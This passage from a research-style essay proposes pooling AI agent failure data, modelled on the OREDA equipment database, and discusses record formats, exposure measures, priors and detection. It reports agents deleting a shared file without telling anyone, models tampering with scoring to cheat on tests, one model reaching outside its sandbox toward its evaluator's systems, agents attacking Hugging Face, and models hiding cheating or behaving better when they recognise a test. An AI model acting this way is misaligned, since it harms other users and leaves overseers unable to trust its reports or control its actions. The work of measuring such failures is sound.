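*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes models of cyberattacks in which criminals use AI, including one of a ransomware attack. Each model is a Bayesian network, a set of linked variables in which the state of one changes the probabilities of others. Its parameters include the number of attackers and the probability that an attacker succeeds with each technique.

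In an example with invented numbers, 100 attackers each try ten times a year, making 1,000 attempts. If an attack needs three techniques that work 50%, 40% and 10% of the time, 2% of attempts succeed, or 20 a year. If AI raised the third technique's success rate from 10% to 20%, successful attacks would double to 40 a year.

The network converts AI models' scores on two hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench, into probabilities that attackers will succeed. Records of real attacks would be a way to check that conversion.

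Pooled data could also help test the assumption that attackers who succeed with one technique are no more likely than others to succeed with another. The network makes this assumption when it multiplies the average probabilities of the techniques an attack requires. If half of all attackers succeed 90% of the time with each of two techniques, and the other half succeed 10% of the time, the average for each technique is 50%. Multiplying the averages gives a 25% chance of succeeding with both, but the true figure is 41% (the average of 81% and 1%). A pool could reveal this difference only if it kept the steps of each attack together in one record.

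*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) uses the same kind of network to estimate whether AI has pushed cyber risk past a set threshold. One of its variables is how much AI has increased the volume of phishing attacks. A developer may notice a customer asking for a thousand suspicious emails, but it doesn't see who opened them. The company that receives the emails usually can't tell which model wrote them. Data pooled by developers alone could therefore supply only part of the evidence.

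Both works deal with people who misuse AI. A model of accidents caused by agents would need estimates of how often an agent does something it isn't allowed to do and how often oversight misses it. These parameters are closer to OREDA's failure rates, so a pool could collect them in much the same way.

### An AI version of an OREDA record

In one of the tests behind Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how AI models behave on safety tests, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it, as Faisal (2026) describes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. If the same thing happened in a company's ordinary work, the company could enter it in four linked records:

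| Record | What it would hold |
|---|---|
| Inventory | Model and exact version, reasoning mode, access channel, standing instructions, tools, permissions, monitoring and human approvals |
| Exposure | Tasks and agent-hours for this set-up each month, including months without failures, and the share of logs searched |
| Failure event | Dates it happened and came to light, what the agent did, whether it completed the task, harm to others, and who or what noticed |
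| Fix | What the company changed, when, and the number of the new inventory record |

The inventory has to be more detailed than most existing forms allow. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, whose forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Developers told them that they need to know the model, its version, the access channel and the user's location to fix a flaw. Most of the systems collect only the model's name or leave the other details to free text.

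The inventory should include the standing instructions because they can change the failure rate as much as a new model can. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions. Under the strictest set, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. But stricter instructions made four of the models cheat more.

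For the same reason, each fix to an agent should start a new inventory record. Replacing a seal returns a compressor to roughly its earlier condition, but changing an agent's instructions changes how every copy behaves. If the company kept adding failures and tasks to the old record, nobody could tell whether the fix had worked.

#### Tasks, hours and people

Exposure needs at least two measures, such as the number of tasks and the hours worked. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo et al., 2026) reports that the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles about every four months. At that pace, tasks could become eight times as long in a year. An agent with a constant hourly error rate would then make eight times as many errors per task, even though it was no less reliable.

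For misuse, the unit matters even more. In Gray Swan's November 2026 competition, 4,508 participants tried to get models to break their safety rules. They succeeded with 2.8% of their 5.7 million messages, but 26% of them succeeded at least once. A risk model needs the rate per person if it starts from the number of attackers, and the rate per message if it starts from the number of messages. Using the wrong rate would change the answer by a factor of about nine.

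#### Severity and repeated failures

OREDA's severity classes describe how far equipment has lost its function. They would miss the harm caused by the agent that deleted the file, because it did free up the space. An AI record therefore needs separate fields for the task's outcome and the harm to others.

To rate harm, a pool could use the four levels in Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, which run from no real damage to irreversible or critical harm. That collection holds 3,607 unverified user reports, of which 121 (3.4%) are severe. This is a share of reports, not of tasks, and it probably overstates how often failures are severe, because people are more likely to post about a disaster than a nuisance.

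*Documented AI Agent Incidents* scores 44 incidents on deception and on overreach, meaning how far an agent knowingly went beyond its task. These scores could help an analyst find similar cases, but two people could disagree about whether an agent that said nothing about a deleted file was deceptive. Recording whether the agent's final report mentioned the deletion, then applying a fixed rule afterwards, would be safer, as the chemical companies planned to do in PERD.

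The pool would also need to count both events and agents. According to Redwood Research, an AI safety group that investigated the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the experiment. About 1,200 used an unapproved message board, and about 700 attacked Hugging Face.

If there were 30,000 agents, the rate was 2.3%. An analyst who treated them as independent would give a 90% interval of 2.2% to 2.5%, but the agents were exchanging messages, so the evidence is much weaker than that interval implies. The record should list "one event, 700 agents" and leave the interpretation to the analyst.

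### Model, tools and human oversight

Whether a failed attempt counts as an incident depends on the definition. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, include near misses. Longpre and colleagues use the word for events that led to harm, loss or a policy violation. If a permission check stops an agent from deleting a file, the event is an incident under Wei and Heim's definition, but under Longpre and colleagues' definition it is one only if the attempt itself broke a policy.

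An equipment boundary would settle such cases, but the choice of boundary greatly affects the rate. In an invented example, a company gives its agents 100,000 tasks. The model tries to delete the wrong files in 200 of them, and permission checks in its tools block 150 of those attempts. In 30 other tasks, the model makes no mistake, but a faulty tool selects the wrong files. Human reviewers stop 60 of the remaining 80 deletions, so 20 go ahead.

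| What lies inside the boundary | Failures | Per 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 200 | 2.0 |
| The model and its tools | 80 | 0.8 |
| The model, its tools and human reviewers | 20 | 0.2 |

The rate of 2.0 is most useful to another company that uses the same model with different tools. The rate of 0.2 describes the harm at this company and may be wrong everywhere else. A pool should record how far each error got so analysts can calculate all three rates.

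Analysts may count the same protection twice if they don't know that a rate already includes its effect. The reviewers miss a quarter of the deletions that reach them, and the rate of 0.2 already includes their work. An analyst who multiplies 0.2 by a quarter gets 0.05, which is four times too low.

Developers and deployers would probably argue about whether a failure falls within the model's boundary or comes from a customer's badly designed tool, since each would rather blame the other.

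### Sellers, buyers or insurers

OREDA's full members are companies that buy equipment, and the manufacturers are only associates. A pool run by AI developers would reverse this arrangement. The developers would decide what counts as a failure of their own products, and their customers might see none of the data.

A pool run by deployers would be closer to OREDA. Banks, hospitals and software companies could contribute data on their agents' failures and exposure, and keep the developers' names in the records. Developers could join as associates and supply version histories in return for feedback on how their models perform in real work. Members could use the results to choose models and negotiate contracts.

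Deployers would also provide more sites. Six developers are too few for a reliable estimate of how much failure rates vary, while data from 200 deployers could show how the same model performs with different tools and reviewers.

The 200 companies would still depend on a small number of models. Trout and colleagues say three providers account for more than 80% of deployments. A single defect could therefore cause failures at most of the companies in the same week, and an analyst should not treat those failures as independent evidence.

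#### Insurers

Trout and colleagues propose that insurers build a shared incident database from public reports and their policyholders' private records. They also suggest that insurers require a structured technical report before they settle a major claim, and work with AI developers to track how much each policyholder uses AI. These steps could provide data on both failures and exposure.

Insurers have an advantage over OREDA because a company that wants its claim paid has a strong reason to report the failure and document it well. Insurers also give up less by sharing AI data than by sharing other data, since Trout and colleagues point out that AI records soon lose their commercial value.

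But insurers wouldn't hear about most near misses, or about losses too small to be worth a claim. Many claims involving AI would also be hard to find, because most of the AI risk that insurers now carry is in ordinary policies that don't mention AI. An insurer might file an AI agent's mistake as a routine professional liability claim.

Trout and colleagues cite the Closed Claims Project, which pooled medical malpractice claims and helped doctors develop safer practices. But a collection of claims, like the hydrogen incident collections, doesn't record exposure. Trout works for a company that insures AI, and several co-authors work for insurers, so their report's optimism about the market deserves some caution.

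| | Developers | Deployers | Insurers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they see best | Versions, internal tests and total use | The effects of a failure, and the tools and people involved | The cost of large losses |
| What they may miss | Harm that customers don't report | Failures before release and changes to a model | Near misses and small losses |
| Main reason to contribute | To learn from rivals' failures | To choose better models | To price policies |
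| Main reason to hold back | Lost sales | Embarrassment and lawsuits | Rivals may win their customers |

No single host has access to all the failure data, so the best arrangement may be several pools with a common record format. Wei and Heim write that the FAA runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of aviation workers. They cite a study of aircraft collisions with wildlife in which air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7%.

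There is demand for more sharing. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts ranked information and incident sharing second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness among ways of improving AI security. But they were ranking systems for exchanging threat intelligence, incident reports and lessons, which can work well without any measure of exposure, such as how many tasks a company's agents perform. Their answers don't show that companies would be willing to report that number.

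### How much AI models differ

A pooled rate is a strong prior only if the things in the pool are similar. Gray Swan's results allow a rough test for AI agents. In December 2026 the company published the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring system and crossing a boundary to finish a task. Gray Swan and Faisal give 12 of the 20 rates:

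| Developer or type | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.8%, 1.1% |
| Anthropic | 4.1%, 4.1%, 14.1% |
| Google | 8.0%, 18.6%, 19.5%, 62.8% |
| Open-weight models, lowest and highest of four | 16.6%, 44.1% |
| xAI | 50.9% |

The average is 20%, and the standard deviation is 21 percentage points. Little of that spread is due to chance. Faisal gives an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, about as wide as 140 independent runs would produce. With that many runs, the standard error for any model would be at most about four points.

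Analysts can use a beta distribution as the prior for a share of runs, as OREDA's handbook uses a gamma distribution for failures per hour. A beta prior with mean m and variance s² carries as much weight as m(1 − m)/s² − 1 observed runs. The rates from the 12 models therefore count for only 2.7 runs of a new model. About 90% of this prior's probability lies between 0.2% and 65%, so it rules out very little.

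The choice of models affects the result. Five of the rates, 0.8%, 4.1%, 8.0%, 50.9% and 62.8%, would give a prior with an average of 25% and a weight of 1.2 runs, because they include the lowest and highest rates. The eight missing rates lie between those two, so the full table would probably give a slightly stronger prior, but still one with the weight of only a few runs.

If a developer runs a new model 20 times and it never cheats, the estimated cheating rate under the 12-model prior drops from 20% to 2.5%. Twenty runs take little effort compared with observing valves for six years, so a developer should simply test the new model for behaviour as common as cheating.

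Knowing a model's developer is of limited help. Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Opus 5.5. A prior based on only the four lowest rates would be much stronger, carrying as much weight as about 73 runs. But those models look alike because the analyst picked them for their low rates, and a new model might not belong with them.

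#### A test with less variation

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), is less discouraging. AISI looked for cheating in its tests of models' hacking ability. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reports that three OpenAI models tried to cheat in 67, 60 and 54 of 475 runs (14.1%, 12.6% and 11.4%). Two Anthropic models did so in 9.1% and 7.8% of runs.

These rates average 11%, and a beta prior fitted to them has the weight of about 150 runs, which is enough to be useful for a similar model on similar tasks. But the five models came from only two developers and all did one kind of work, so the prior might be far too narrow for a Google model or an accounting agent.

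Failure rates also depend on definitions. Kouremetis reports that the US standards institute, NIST, found cheating in 0.3% of logs from the hacking test Cybench, while another audit found it in 3.4% of successful runs. Kouremetis found it in 37.1% of successful runs. Models passed 41.5% of the time but only 26.1% honestly, so 15.4% of all runs passed by cheating, which is still about 50 times NIST's figure. Different models and detection methods could explain much of the gap, but a pool that merged the three sets of results would produce a meaningless average.

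### Objections to an AI failure rate

A developer-run pool with six members would struggle to keep them anonymous, as OREDA does, and differences in usage would make the largest companies even easier to recognise. Releasing only the mean and the spread would help a little. A better answer is a pool run by deployers, which could name the models, as Gray Swan already does when it publishes cheating rates, and hide the banks and hospitals that use them.

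AI models also change faster than a pool can gather enough data on them. Trout and colleagues argue that conventional actuarial models will always lag behind AI, and the difference between Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 supports this. But AI agents build up exposure much faster than valves do. Uber's 200,000 agent sessions a day add up to about 36 million in six months.

If a failure happens once in a million sessions, a company of that size would expect 36 in six months and wouldn't need a pool to estimate the rate. If it happens once in 100 million, the company would have about a 70% chance of seeing none. Pooling would help most with failures this rare, because twenty such companies together would expect about seven, which is enough for a rough estimate while the model is still in use. For rarer failures, even the pool might record none before the next version arrived.

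Some parts of the system change more slowly than the model. A company may replace its model twice a year but keep the same approval process. Records of how often people approve a harmful action could therefore remain useful longer than records of how often a particular model proposes one.

Undetected failures are a harder problem. AISI used an AI monitor to search for cheating and treats its results as a lower bound, because the monitor may have missed some cases. The models didn't reliably disclose their cheating when asked, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it. A pool that relied on agents' own reports would reward developers whose models didn't report their failures.

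Members could estimate how many failures they miss by searching the same logs in two independent ways. Suppose a monitor finds 60 failures, human reviewers find 40, and 30 appear on both lists. The monitor found 30 of the reviewers' 40, which suggests that it catches three quarters of all failures. The estimated total is then 60 / 0.75 = 80. The two searches together found 70, so about 10 were missed. The estimate will be too low if the same failures tend to escape both searches, as when an agent hides a failure well enough to fool both. Members could also plant known failures in the logs and count how many are found, but this tests only the kinds of failure that someone thought to plant.

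Models may also behave differently in tests than in ordinary use. Tests can exaggerate a failure rate by putting unusual pressure on a model. In AISI's most striking case, a misconfigured task was impossible to solve, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own infrastructure. Tests can also understate the rate if a model recognises the test and behaves better than it otherwise would.

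This is a reason for a pool to collect operating data. If a model cheats in 4% of test runs and 0.1% of customers' tasks, the test overstates the rate of cheating by a factor of 40. Developers could use a pool to calculate that factor for many models. If it stayed close to 40, they could use a new model's test result to make a reasonable first estimate of its rate in customers' tasks before release. If it varied from 5 to 500, they would know not to base an estimate on the test. Trout and colleagues would need this kind of comparison to justify their proposal that insurers use test scores as "quasi-actuarial data" when setting prices.

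No reply fully answers the objection that catastrophes have no record. If agents have completed ten billion tasks without a catastrophe, the 95% upper bound on the rate is 3 per ten billion tasks. If agents perform a billion tasks a day, that bound still allows a catastrophe about every three days. To rule out a rate above one a century, agents would have to work at that pace for 300 years without a catastrophe, and their models would have to stay the same throughout.

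A pool could count precursors instead, such as agents that escape a test environment or keep working after an order to stop. Those counts would show whether dangerous situations were becoming more common. As with near misses in aviation, the risk model would still need the probability that a precursor leads to catastrophe, and a pool with no recorded catastrophes could not supply it.

### What a pool could and could not estimate

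| Risk parameter | Could a pool inform it? | Who would need to contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per task that an agent takes a forbidden action | Yes, for a given version and set-up | Deployers and developers |
| Chance that monitoring or a reviewer misses it | Yes, if members plant known failures or search logs twice | Deployers |
| Chance that a safeguard fails to stop a harmful request | Partly, because attackers change their methods | Developers and outside testers |
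| Chance that an attacker succeeds with a technique | Partly, because failed attacks often go unnoticed | Victims and security firms |
| Number of attackers | Only a minimum | Developers and security firms |
| Damage per successful attack | Yes for ordinary losses, poorly for the largest | Insurers and victims |
| Chance that a precursor ends in catastrophe | No | – |

Among the parameters a pool could help estimate, it would help least with the number of attackers. A developer can count the accounts it has closed for misuse, but one criminal may have opened 50 of them, and a criminal who runs an open-weight model on a private computer won't appear in any developer's records. The count might help show whether attacks are increasing, provided developers didn't change how hard they looked for misuse.

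Damage is easier to measure, but a few huge losses can dominate the total, as they do for banks. An AI pool would start with far fewer recorded losses than ORX has, so it could help an insurer estimate the cost of a typical deleted database long before it could help much in estimating the cost of an attack that shut down a power grid.

The parameters for forbidden actions and missed failures are the best place to start. Deployers can count both from logs many of them already keep, and multiplying them in a risk model gives the rate of failures that nobody stops. The pool should publish the spread between companies alongside the average. If one company's reviewers miss 5% of forbidden actions and another's miss 60%, a hospital that has never tested its own reviewers shouldn't assume they miss 30%.
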